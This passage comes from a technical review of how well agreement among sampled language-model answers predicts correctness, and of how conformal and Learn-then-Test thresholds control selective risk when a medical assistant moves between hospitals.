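In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation. They treat the largest semantic cluster's share of the samples as the model's confidence, and call the model semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often that cluster is right.

The argument concerns base models, which developers have trained on existing text but not yet tuned to follow instructions. This training lowers a loss, which for each text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a base model has 70% confidence on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiply the probability of every wording in the largest cluster by 0.64, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The confidence falls to 60%, and the average loss falls by

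0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.3) = 0.023 nats per question

If training has already found every improvement of this kind, the model can't be overconfident in this way. The same reasoning rules out underconfidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such adjustment lowers its loss. The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. They assume that training finds every adjustment that is easy for the model to learn, a weaker assumption than that training finds the best possible model. They also argue that the adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes anything, how its answers will be distributed over different meanings. A model that writes one token at a time needs this prediction from the start, because to make "Paris" a less likely final answer, it must lower the probability of openings such as "It's" according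 to how often they lead to Paris. The paper proves that a model with this prediction could make the adjustment with little extra computation, but not that it would learn to do so in training.

This leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Tuning a model on human preferences or on rewards may break the calibration, because it no longer minimises the same kind of loss. Step-by-step reasoning may also break it, because on a hard problem the model can't predict its answer before doing the working.

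Nakkiran and colleagues tested the predictions in more than 650 experiments, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, two sets of mathematics questions and two sets of questions on general facts. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident, and preference tuning may be the cause. Among three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, the base version and a version tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version tuned further on preferences. This fits the theory, because training on example answers minimises the same kind of loss as pretraining.

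With step-by-step reasoning, base models became underconfident on the mathematics questions. On a set of school problems, the largest cluster of answers was nearly always right but contained much less than 100% of the samples. A poorly calibrated model can therefore make few errors, but a strict threshold would withhold many of its correct answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by training a small add-on for five base models to predict the model's own final answers from the question, without any reasoning. Models whose answers the add-on predicted well also tended to be well calibrated. A hospital with access to a base model's internal numbers could run this test on questions without known correct answers.

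A good result would not be enough, however, because the theory also requires the questions to resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail, for example, on a set of questions about common misconceptions. They add that a model can be calibrated on each of two collections of questions if it can easily tell which collection a question comes from. The antibiotic question doesn't meet this condition, because its wording is the same at hospitals A and B but the right answer differs. The model can't be calibrated at both hospitals on such questions. Including the local drug list in the prompt would at least give the model a way to tell the hospitals apart.

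Lowering the sampling temperature makes the most likely answer more common among the samples without making it correct more often, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration from systems that sample at temperatures below 1.

### How tuning makes models overconfident

Hospitals rarely use base models, so the second prediction matters most to them. A simple reward shows how training can make a model's answers agree more often than they are right. Suppose a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and on some group of questions its most frequent answer is right 60% of the time and its second most frequent 40%. If it gives the two answers in those proportions, it earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average. If it always gives the first, it earns 0.60. The reward therefore favours 100% agreement on answers that are right 60% of the time. Hu, Zhang and colleagues also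 blame right-or-wrong rewards for some of the damage to calibration in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026).

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They took each option's probability as the model's confidence in it. Tuning raised accuracy by about four percentage points on average, but it also raised expected calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19. The error rose further, to 0.22, when they used the chat format, which marks which text is the user's and which is the model's. The combined effect of tuning and the chat format varied widely between models. The error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the 4-billion-parameter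 Gemma 3.

These experiments did not use sampled answers, but that matters little for one-letter answers, because at temperature 1 an option's probability is the share of samples that would choose it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked models to rate their confidence in an answer, presenting it as either the model's own or the user's. Confidence in the same answer was on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher when they presented it as the model's own. That finding applies to systems that ask a model to rate itself, and is less relevant to those that measure agreement between samples.

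*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used sampled answers to graduate-level science questions with four options. On average, 89% of the 50 samples from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, gave the majority answer, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. But GPT-4.1's majority answers were right slightly less often, 48% of the time compared with 52% for mini. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and in nearly half of those the majority answer was wrong.

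The samples in Ding's study came from students who wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact version of the model. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions, and the larger model's sampled answers again agreed with each other more often, although the two models were equally accurate. Overconfidence from tuning would explain this pattern, but Ding compared two tuned models, so the study can't show that tuning was the cause. Multiple-choice questions may also exaggerate agreement, because a model can favour an option for its position in the list.

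Training with different rewards might avoid the problem. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method that rewards each sampled answer for a combination of correctness and consistency with the other samples. This changes the distribution of the model's answers, whereas most earlier methods train the model to state its confidence in words. A hospital that buys a finished model can't choose how it was rewarded, so it still has to check how well agreement among that model's answers predicts correctness.

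### How reasoning changes agreement

The theory does not predict how reasoning will change calibration, and the results differ. In Nakkiran and colleagues' mathematics experiments, reasoning made base models underconfident. Instruction-tuned models with reasoning were underconfident on school problems and overconfident on harder ones. In Ding's study, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step reduced its calibration error on the science questions from 0.30 to 0.22.

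In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared the wrong answers that open-weight Qwen3 models gave with reasoning switched on and off. The comparison covered two model sizes, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and five sets of questions. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem and estimated the chance that two wrong answers would be the same. This chance was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. The models also solved more problems with reasoning, which could distort the comparison by leaving only the hardest ones. But the result held on problems that the model often got wrong in both modes, in all nine comparisons that had enough of them.

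Errors that coincide across samples are dangerous for abstention because they look like agreement. But there were also far fewer errors to catch, as the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Whether reasoning makes a threshold safer depends on which of these changes is larger.

Agreement may also rank answers less well when a model reasons at length. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.71 for agreement between two samples, depending on the subject, and finds that agreement is a weaker signal with long reasoning than with short. In one of Althoubi's comparisons at 8 billion parameters, a high probability for the final answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off, but with errors when it was on. A hospital that switches reasoning on should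 therefore set its threshold again, even if it changes nothing else.

### Selective risk at a second hospital

The number of errors and the ease of spotting them enter the formula for selective risk separately. Let e be the share of all the model's answers that are wrong, before any abstention. Let w be the share of wrong answers that the threshold accepts, and c the share of right answers it accepts. Out of all questions, the system gives a wrong answer to a share ew and a right answer to a share (1 − e)c. So

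Answer rate = ew + (1 − e)c

Selective risk = ew / (ew + (1 − e)c)

Suppose 20% of the model's answers at hospital A are wrong, and the threshold accepts 30% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones. Selective risk is then 0.06 / 0.78, or 7.7%. The table compares this with two possibilities at hospital B, where 40% of the answers are wrong. In the last row, the threshold also accepts a larger share of the wrong answers.

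| Situation | e | w | c | Answer rate | Selective risk | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 78% | 7.7% | 0.80 |
| Hospital B, more errors | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 66% | 18.2% | 0.80 |
| Hospital B, more errors that are also harder to spot | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 74% | 27.0% | 0.70 |

The AUROC column treats the score as having two values, "accept" and "withhold", and counts ties as half. Hospital A has 20 wrong and 80 right answers in every 100, which make 1,600 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. In 14 × 72 = 1,008 of these pairs, the threshold withholds the wrong answer and accepts the right one. In another 544, it accepts both or withholds both, so the AUROC is (1,008 + 272) / 1,600 = 0.80. With 40 wrong and 60 right answers, there are 2,400 pairs, and the same count gives (1,512 + 408) / 2,400 = 0.80. The AUROC of such a score is (1 + c − w) / 2, which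 does not contain e. The same holds for a score with many values. A hospital could therefore confirm that the score ranks its answers as well as it did at A and still have more than twice A's selective risk.

The answer rate is no better as a warning, since it falls by only four percentage points between the first and last rows while selective risk more than triples.

Writing the risk as odds separates what a threshold can control from what it can't:

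risk / (1 − risk) = e / (1 − e) × w / c

The first factor depends on the model and the questions, and the threshold changes only the second. At hospital B, where e is 0.4, w/c must fall from 1/3 to 1/8 to bring selective risk back to 7.7%. If c stayed at 0.9, the threshold would have to accept only 11% of wrong answers. A stricter threshold usually rejects more right answers too, and it may not reach the target. Suppose 15% of wrong answers and 60% of right ones have a discrete semantic entropy of zero. The strictest threshold that still accepts any answers then gives a w/c of 1/4 and a selective risk of 14%.

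The same formula shows why calibration at one hospital doesn't guarantee it at another. Suppose answers with a certain score are right 90% of the time at A, where e is 0.2. If e is 0.4 at B, and right and wrong answers each keep the same distribution of scores, then by Bayes' rule answers with that score are right only 77% of the time at B. A confidence threshold keeps its meaning only if accuracy at each score is the same for the new questions.

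*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) defines selective risk and the answer rate as averages over the population in which the system runs, so both can differ between populations even when the threshold stays the same. The paper concerns classifiers and uses "label shift" for cases whose true label is missing from the classifier's list, not for a change in the error rate.

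It is possible to bound the damage if someone knows how much the hospitals differ. Debeaupuis (2025), in *Hierarchical biomarker thresholding*, does this for thresholds on biomarker scores, which sort patients into two groups. The result carries over to abstention if accepting a wrong answer and withholding a right one count as equally bad mistakes. Leaving aside the uncertainty from a finite sample, the rate of such mistakes rises by at most

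2|e_B − e_A| + e_A|w_B − w_A| + (1 − e_A)|c_B − c_A|

In the table, 14% of all answers at A lead to one of these mistakes. For the last row, the bound allows that rate to rise by 44 percentage points, to 58%, and the actual rate is 26%. The bound is loose, but it shows that differences in scores matter only if they move answers across the threshold. We can't use it to certify a threshold for B in advance, because e, w and c at B are unknown until someone labels cases there.

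### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction doesn't need a calibrated model. It uses labelled cases to choose a cut-off that holds for new cases from the same population. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is higher when the candidate answer y fits the question x less well.
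2. Compute the score of the true answer for each of n cases in a calibration set that the model has not seen in training.
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new question, return every candidate answer whose score is at or below the cut-off.

The set then contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. With 99 calibration cases and a miss rate α of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. If there are no ties, the new case's true answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. The guarantee holds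 even if the score is useless, though the sets will then be large.

Cases from hospital B come from a different population than A's. If the model does worse on B's questions, their true answers will land in the last ten places more than 10% of the time. The procedure doesn't correct for this, and labelling more cases at A doesn't help, because it only makes the cut-off more precise for A.

The guarantee is also an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. A hospital draws its calibration set only once, so its set coverage can differ from the 90% average. Coverage will usually be between 83% and 95% with 99 calibration cases, and between 88% and 92% with 1,000.

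Averaging over patients can hide a failure in a small group. Suppose the sets always contain the true answer for ordinary questions, which are 90% of the total at A, but never for questions from the transplant unit. Coverage at A is 90%, as guaranteed. If transplant questions make up 30% of the total at B, coverage there is 70%, even though the system performs the same on each kind of question. Angelopoulos and Bates describe how to prevent this by choosing a separate cut-off for each group. This requires labelled cases from every group and knowing in advance which groups matter.

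They also give a bound that covers any kind of shift. Let ε be the largest difference between the two hospitals in the probability of any event involving a question and its true answer. Set coverage at B is then at least 1 − α − 2ε. If ε were 0.05, a 90% guarantee would fall to 80%. Small differences therefore weaken the guarantee only slightly, but nobody knows ε in advance, and it may be much larger than 0.05.

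Conformal prediction is awkward to apply to free text because it needs a score for the true answer, which can be worded in many ways. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) notes that some methods replace the true answer with any answer that an entailment test accepts. The guarantee then covers only whether an answer passes that test, and an incomplete or misleading answer may pass.

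An abstaining system gives a doctor a single answer or none, rather than a set of candidate answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes coverage by a set from the error rate among the single answers that the system gives. Some conformal methods for abstention instead control the probability that the system answers and is wrong, which is ew in the notation above, without the division by the answer rate. A system that answers one question in ten and gets half of those wrong has an ew of only 5%, even though half the answers a doctor reads are wrong.

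### How Learn then Test certifies a threshold

Learn then Test can control selective risk itself. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test. Many earlier methods require the risk to fall steadily as the cut-off becomes stricter, which selective risk doesn't always do, as the ten-question example from hospital A showed. Their method has no such requirement. For abstention it works as follows:

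1. List some thresholds, and choose a target risk α and a tolerated chance of failure δ.
2. For each threshold, assume that its selective risk is above α.
3. Use the calibration set to compute a p-value, the chance of seeing so few errors among the accepted answers if the risk were exactly α.
4. Keep the thresholds whose p-values are small enough after a correction for the number of tests.
5. Choose any threshold that remains, for example the one with the highest answer rate.

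With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, every remaining threshold has a true selective risk of at most α in the population from which the set was drawn. This is more useful to a single hospital than a guarantee about the average over many possible calibration sets, because the chance that the hospital's own set was misleading is at most δ.

Suppose the target error rate is 10%, δ is 10%, and a threshold accepts 50 calibration answers. The threshold passes if one answer is wrong (p = 0.034) but fails if two are wrong (p = 0.112), even though the observed error rate is then only 4%. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, so with ten thresholds the p-value must be 0.01 or less, and this threshold passes only if all 50 answers are right.

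Fixed-sequence testing avoids most of this penalty. The hospital orders the thresholds before it looks at the calibration labels, compares each threshold's p-value with the full δ, and stops at the first failure. A natural order runs from strict to lenient, but the search can end at once if the strictest threshold accepts too few answers. In this example, a threshold that accepts fewer than 22 answers can't pass even if all of them are correct.

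The procedure may also certify no threshold, which is sometimes the correct outcome. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) applies similar tests to a system that answers mathematics questions. One version uses a development set to pick a single threshold and the calibration set to test it, so it needs no correction for multiple tests. This version certified a threshold in 12 of 20 splits of the data. The certificate applies to the whole frozen system, so changing any part of it requires a new test.

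*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the risk of a chosen threshold and the quality of the score as separate problems, but its guarantees also assume exchangeable or independent cases. That assumption can fail even within one hospital. Debeaupuis warns that several measurements from one patient are not independent, and that counting them as independent overstates precision. By the same logic, 500 questions about 50 patients provide less information than 500 questions about 500 patients.

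The certificate applies only to the hospital population it was made for. Hospital A could correctly certify that its threshold keeps selective risk below 10%, since the true figure in the table is 7.7%. The same threshold has a selective risk of 27.0% in the last row, which does not contradict the certificate. The chance of failure δ covers the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample of cases from A, but does not account for how often hospitals differ.

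### What reweighting can repair

If only the mix of questions changes, labelled cases from A can still be useful. Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration case a weight equal to the probability of its question at B divided by its probability at A, so cases more common at B than at A have more influence on the cut-off. Angelopoulos and Bates show that this restores the original guarantee, provided the weights are right and the relation between question and true answer is the same at both hospitals. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes similar weighting for methods that predict a full distribution of outcomes.

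The same weights can correct an estimate of selective risk. Suppose hospital A has labelled 1,000 questions, 100 of them from its transplant unit. The threshold accepts 700 ordinary answers (35 wrong) and 50 transplant answers (15 wrong), so selective risk at A is 50/750, or 6.7%. At hospital B, 30% of questions concern transplants, so each transplant case gets a weight of 3 and each ordinary case a weight of 0.78. The estimate for B is (27 + 45) / (544 + 150), or 10.4%. B could calculate this from A's labels and the mix of its own questions, without labelling any answers itself, and choose a stricter threshold.

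Reweighting becomes unreliable when it depends on a few cases. The effective sample size measures this, and equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example, A's 1,000 questions are equivalent to about 690 equally weighted ones. If only 10 of them had come from the transplant unit, each would need a weight of 30, and the effective sample size would be about 105. If none had come from the unit, reweighting could not correct for their absence.

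*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) shows this drawback in practice, though for predictions of engineering quantities rather than text. Under a mild shift, weighting raised average coverage from 0.91 to 0.95, and coverage in the worst-served group from 0.83 to 0.92. But the weighted method abstained more as the effective sample size fell, even when it used the exact weights. Under a severe shift, it kept its coverage on nearly every dataset but left many cases unanswered.

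Exact weights are rarely available in a hospital. Transplant questions are easy to count, but no one can look up the probability of a free-text question. Someone has to estimate the weights from samples of both hospitals' questions, and any important difference the estimate misses will remain uncorrected. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines what can still be certified when the shift is estimated.

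Weights based on questions can't correct for a change in the right answers, even with perfect knowledge of B's questions. For example, the antibiotic question may be exactly as common at B as at A, so its weight is 1 and the calibration set still lists nitrofurantoin as the right answer.

A rise in the error rate is sometimes repairable in another way. If the shares w and c are the same at both hospitals, B can work out e from its answer rate:

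e = (c − answer rate) / (c − w)

In the second row of the table, the answer rate of 66% gives e = 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.4, which is correct, so B could calculate its selective risk of 18.2% without labels. But in the last row, where w has also risen, the answer rate of 74% gives an e of 0.27 and a selective risk of 10.8%, while the true values are 0.4 and 27.0%. B could not detect this error from the scores alone.

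## Experiments with short answers

Most experiments on agreement between samples use questions whose answer is a name, a date or one sentence, because these are the easiest to mark right or wrong. In the best-known experiments, Farquhar and colleagues (2024) tested semantic entropy on sets of questions drawn from trivia, general knowledge, real Google searches, biomedicine and school arithmetic. Six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered 400 questions from each set in single sentences averaging about 96 characters. Some of the sets come with passages that contain the answers, but Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference and marked it right or wrong.

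Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, meaning that it ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one about four times in five. The three alternatives did so about seven times in ten. Entropy computed from token probabilities, without grouping answers by meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.691. P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers and then asks whether the main answer is true, had 0.698. A classifier that predicts correctness from the model's hidden states had 0.687. Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size.

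Farquhar and colleagues also measured how much accuracy improves when a system refuses to answer the most uncertain questions. They used the area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC), which is the accuracy of the answers given, averaged over all answer rates. The prediction rejection ratio also starts from this average. Semantic entropy beat the baselines on AURAC too. However, AURAC is hard to compare between models because an uninformative uncertainty score gets an AURAC equal to the model's overall accuracy. An accurate model therefore gets a high AURAC even if the uncertainty score is uninformative.

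Some of the wrong answers in these tests were errors that a model repeats every time, which semantic entropy can't detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well it detects arbitrary errors, and conclude that arbitrary errors were one of the main kinds of mistake. That conclusion was reasonable for the models of 2023, but later experiments suggest that whether it holds depends heavily on the model.

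### Whether the lead has lasted

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) repeated the comparison on two newer models, using the same sampling settings and three sets of questions. With labels from a model judge, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.760 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.712 for Mistral 7B, higher than five other scores. Perplexity, which depends only on an answer's average token probability, was next highest on Llama at 0.725. When the prompt included five example answers, perplexity rose to 0.784 and semantic entropy to 0.773. Examples encourage the model to use one format, which probably leaves less variation in wording for semantic entropy to remove.

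The lead disappeared in a larger comparison. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on eight sets of questions, with 500 answers for each combination. The paper's own score needs only one answer. At each token, it computes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. It takes the average and the maximum over the answer, converts each to a percentile among the tokens of reference answers, and combines the two percentiles as a geometric mean. If the average is at the 60th percentile and the maximum at the 95th, the score is √(0.60 × 0.95), or 0.75.

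This score had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of comparisons, but the difference in overall ranking was not statistically significant. The test may slightly overstate the score's performance, because the 500 answers used to measure AUROC also supplied the reference percentiles. A simpler baseline, the plain average of token entropy, needs no reference answers and also did well. It beat semantic entropy on all eight sets with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. Semantic entropy's AUROC on this model ranged from 0.53 to 0.65, and was 0.60 on the biomedical questions. These values are much lower than the 2024 results, and a hospital that pays for ten extra samples per question would want to know whether they add anything for its model.

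The best score also depends on the task. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* compared 46 scores on four tasks, using Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models. It compared the rankings of the scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For a given model, rankings on different tasks had an average τ of 0.09 to 0.13. For short factual questions, rankings from different models had a τ of 0.66. A hospital can therefore learn more from tests of another model on similar questions than from tests of its own model on a different task.

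For short factual answers, the paper suggests scores such as eccentricity, which are based on contradictions between samples, when only text is available. When token probabilities are also available, it recommends the probability of the whole answer as a baseline that takes little compute. A more elaborate method, claim-conditioned probability, checks whether the likely alternatives to each token would change the meaning. Scores that measure how unusual an answer's hidden state is compared with a reference set performed badly in almost all cases.

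Most scores were close to chance at predicting whether an answer was faithful to a passage in the prompt. This matters for hospitals because a natural way to build a prescribing assistant is to put the local guideline in the prompt. For the larger Llama 2 model, answer length was the best predictor of unfaithful answers, with an AUROC of 0.75.

### How answer length distorts the comparison

Longer answers can contain more errors. In the faithfulness task, where people marked the errors, the larger Llama 2 model's error rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest fifth. Length can also make a score look good when the labels are faulty.

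Suppose the reference answer is "nitrofurantoin" and a model writes "The recommended first choice is nitrofurantoin". The F1 score, a common measure of word overlap, combines the share of the model's words that are in the reference (one in six) with the share of the reference's words that the model used (all of them), which gives 0.29. Many experiments label an answer wrong if its overlap is below 0.3 or 0.5, so they would count this correct answer as an error. The full sentence also has a lower probability than the single word, so a score based on that probability appears to detect an error when it has only detected a wordy answer.

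Santilli and colleagues prove that labelling errors are worse when they and the uncertainty score depend on the same thing, such as length, than when they are random. Random errors don't favour any score, but a shared dependence creates a bias that can change which score comes first. In their experiments with eight uncertainty scores, four models and four sets of questions, the ranking of the scores changed with the labelling method.

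*The Illusion of Progress* compared perplexity and semantic entropy on real Google searches answered by Mistral 7B. With overlap labels, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852, slightly above semantic entropy's 0.836. With a model judge, perplexity fell to 0.584, not much better than guessing, and semantic entropy fell to 0.729. (The paper reports perplexity's fall as 45.9%, which divides by the lower value. Measured from the starting value, it is 31%.) Anyone who chose between the two scores using the overlap results would have picked perplexity, which did worse under the model judge.

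The two papers seem to disagree about answer length as a measure of uncertainty. Santilli and colleagues found that it ranked last once model judges supplied the labels, while *The Illusion of Progress* found that simple length statistics could match semantic entropy. They may be measuring different things, since Santilli and colleagues used the length of one answer, whereas the other paper's statistics include the mean and standard deviation of answer length. If the standard deviation is taken over samples for the same question, it partly measures disagreement among the answers, because answers that differ in content often differ in length.

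Counting only how much of the reference appears in the answer avoids penalising wordiness, but a model could then get full marks by listing nitrofurantoin, trimethoprim and fosfomycin together. Model judges are better, although Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model to judge correctness and compute uncertainty, because its mistakes could then affect both. The length problem probably has little effect on Farquhar and colleagues' main results, because they used GPT-4 to judge correctness and checked its judgements against human ones.

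### Wrong answers on which the samples agree

Better labels can't help detect errors that a model repeats in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured these errors separately. They generated each model's most likely answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. On trivia and science questions, semantic entropy detected the other errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54.

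The low values follow almost directly from the definition. Suppose every wrong answer has zero entropy, and so do 80% of right answers. Each wrong answer then ties with 80% of the right ones and has lower entropy than the other 20%, which gives an AUROC of 0.40. The more informative finding is that these errors are often specific to one model. When the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Using a second model may therefore help detect errors that more samples from the first would miss.

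Tan and colleagues trained probes on labelled answers to predict correctness rather than semantic entropy. When trained and tested on the same kind of question, probes that used only the original model's hidden states had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors. Giving the answer to a second model and adding a probe of its hidden states raised the range to 0.81 to 0.93.

Common misconceptions produce the same failure. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. With five samples per question, average entropy was higher for wrong answers (0.115) than for right ones (0.060), as expected, but the AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

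A probe can do better because hidden states contain information missing from the final wording. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a mathematics question. A very small model's samples agree on a wrong answer, but its hidden state resembles those associated with uncertainty. This single example shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

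### Reaching a strict error target

Phillips and colleagues examined how these errors affect a threshold. They tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical research questions (BioASQ) and medical examination questions rewritten to need free-text answers (MedicalQA). Each model answered 1,000 questions per set, giving one answer at temperature 0.1 and ten samples at temperature 1 for each question. They used a model judge to label the answers and discrete semantic entropy as the uncertainty score.

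They used 700 questions to train a correctness probe, 150 to set thresholds and 150 to test them. The probe reads the hidden state just before the model starts its answer. They also combined the probe with semantic entropy, weighting the two with a logistic regression. In the table, "both" means this combination. The last two columns give the target calibration error (TCE), and lower is better.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, probe | AUROC, both | TCE, semantic entropy | TCE, both |
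|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 64% | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.041 | 0.049 |
| | BioASQ | 48% | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.702 | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| | MedicalQA | 22% | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.666 | 0.332 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3 4B | TriviaQA | 52% | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.045 | 0.077 |
| | BioASQ | 40% | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.722 | 0.197 | 0.389 |
| | MedicalQA | 23% | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.681 | 0.598 | 0.374 |
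| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 56% | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.215 | 0.057 |
| | BioASQ | 36% | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.761 | 0.094 | 0.079 |
| | MedicalQA | 17% | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.789 | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Ministral 8B | TriviaQA | 72% | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| | BioASQ | 50% | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.791 | 0.071 | 0.061 |
| | MedicalQA | 23% | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.628 | 0.196 | 0.532 |

On the same trivia questions, semantic entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.752 for Gemma to 0.884 for Llama. This is a much wider spread than Farquhar and colleagues found between model families, so a hospital can't assume that a score tested on one model will work as well on another.

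Target calibration error (TCE) measures how far a threshold's actual selective risk is from its target. For each target from 5% to 30%, Phillips and colleagues choose a threshold on the calibration set, measure the selective risk on the test set, and take the absolute difference between that risk and the target. TCE is the average of these differences. If thresholds chosen for targets of 10%, 20% and 30% have actual risks of 18%, 23% and 29%, the differences are 8, 3 and 1 percentage points, and TCE is 0.04. A risk above the target raises TCE as much as one equally far below it, though a hospital would care much more about a risk above the target.

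Questions with zero entropy are the main obstacle to meeting a strict target. For Qwen on TriviaQA, many right and wrong answers had an entropy of exactly zero, so even the strictest threshold that allows any answers allows all of those wrong ones.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a low selective risk. On BioASQ, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC for Ministral (0.811) than for the other three models. Yet neither semantic entropy nor the other entropy-based scores brought Ministral's selective risk down to 15% at any useful answer rate. When Phillips and colleagues set thresholds for stricter risk targets, the actual risk stayed well above those targets. Adding the probe lowered the minimum risk and brought the actual risk closer to them.

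The test sets are small for checking whether thresholds meet strict risk targets. If a threshold accepts 60 of the 150 test answers and six of those 60 are wrong, the observed risk is 10%, but the true risk could plausibly be from 4% to 20%. The method of choosing thresholds also lacks the statistical correction that Learn then Test applies, so some thresholds will pass by luck and do worse on new questions.

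### What the correctness probe adds

Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding a probe generally improves both the ranking of answers and the control of selective risk. The improvement is clearest for scores that take little compute. On TriviaQA, the probe raised the average AUROC of a score based on token probabilities from 0.65 to 0.81.

The benefit to semantic entropy itself is much less consistent. In the table, the combination has a higher AUROC than semantic entropy alone in five of the 12 rows, and a lower TCE in five. Average TCE fell from 0.084 to 0.053 on TriviaQA, largely because of Gemma, but rose from 0.109 to 0.156 on BioASQ. For Qwen on TriviaQA, adding the probe improved AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910 but made TCE worse. A hospital that runs its own model and has labelled questions should test whether a probe helps before relying on one.

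Phillips and colleagues note that MedicalQA is an exception. Average TCE there was 0.411 with semantic entropy and 0.494 with the combination. They suggest that a probe is harder to calibrate when a model gets few questions right. The training method may also contribute, because the regression that combines the scores was fitted on the same 700 questions as the probe. A probe appears more accurate on questions it has already seen, so the regression may give it too much weight. Phillips and colleagues expect this effect to be mild. But for Ministral, combining semantic entropy (AUROC 0.772) with a probe (AUROC 0.569) gave an AUROC of 0.628.

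The highest TCE values on MedicalQA can be misleading. When no answers pass a threshold, there is no selective risk to measure, so the calculation uses the model's overall error rate instead. Gemma got 83% of these questions wrong, which gives a system that never answers a TCE of about 0.65. The combined score had a TCE of 0.657, so it probably withheld every answer. That would be sensible for a model with such a high error rate, even though it produces a high TCE.

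### Programs that agree and are wrong

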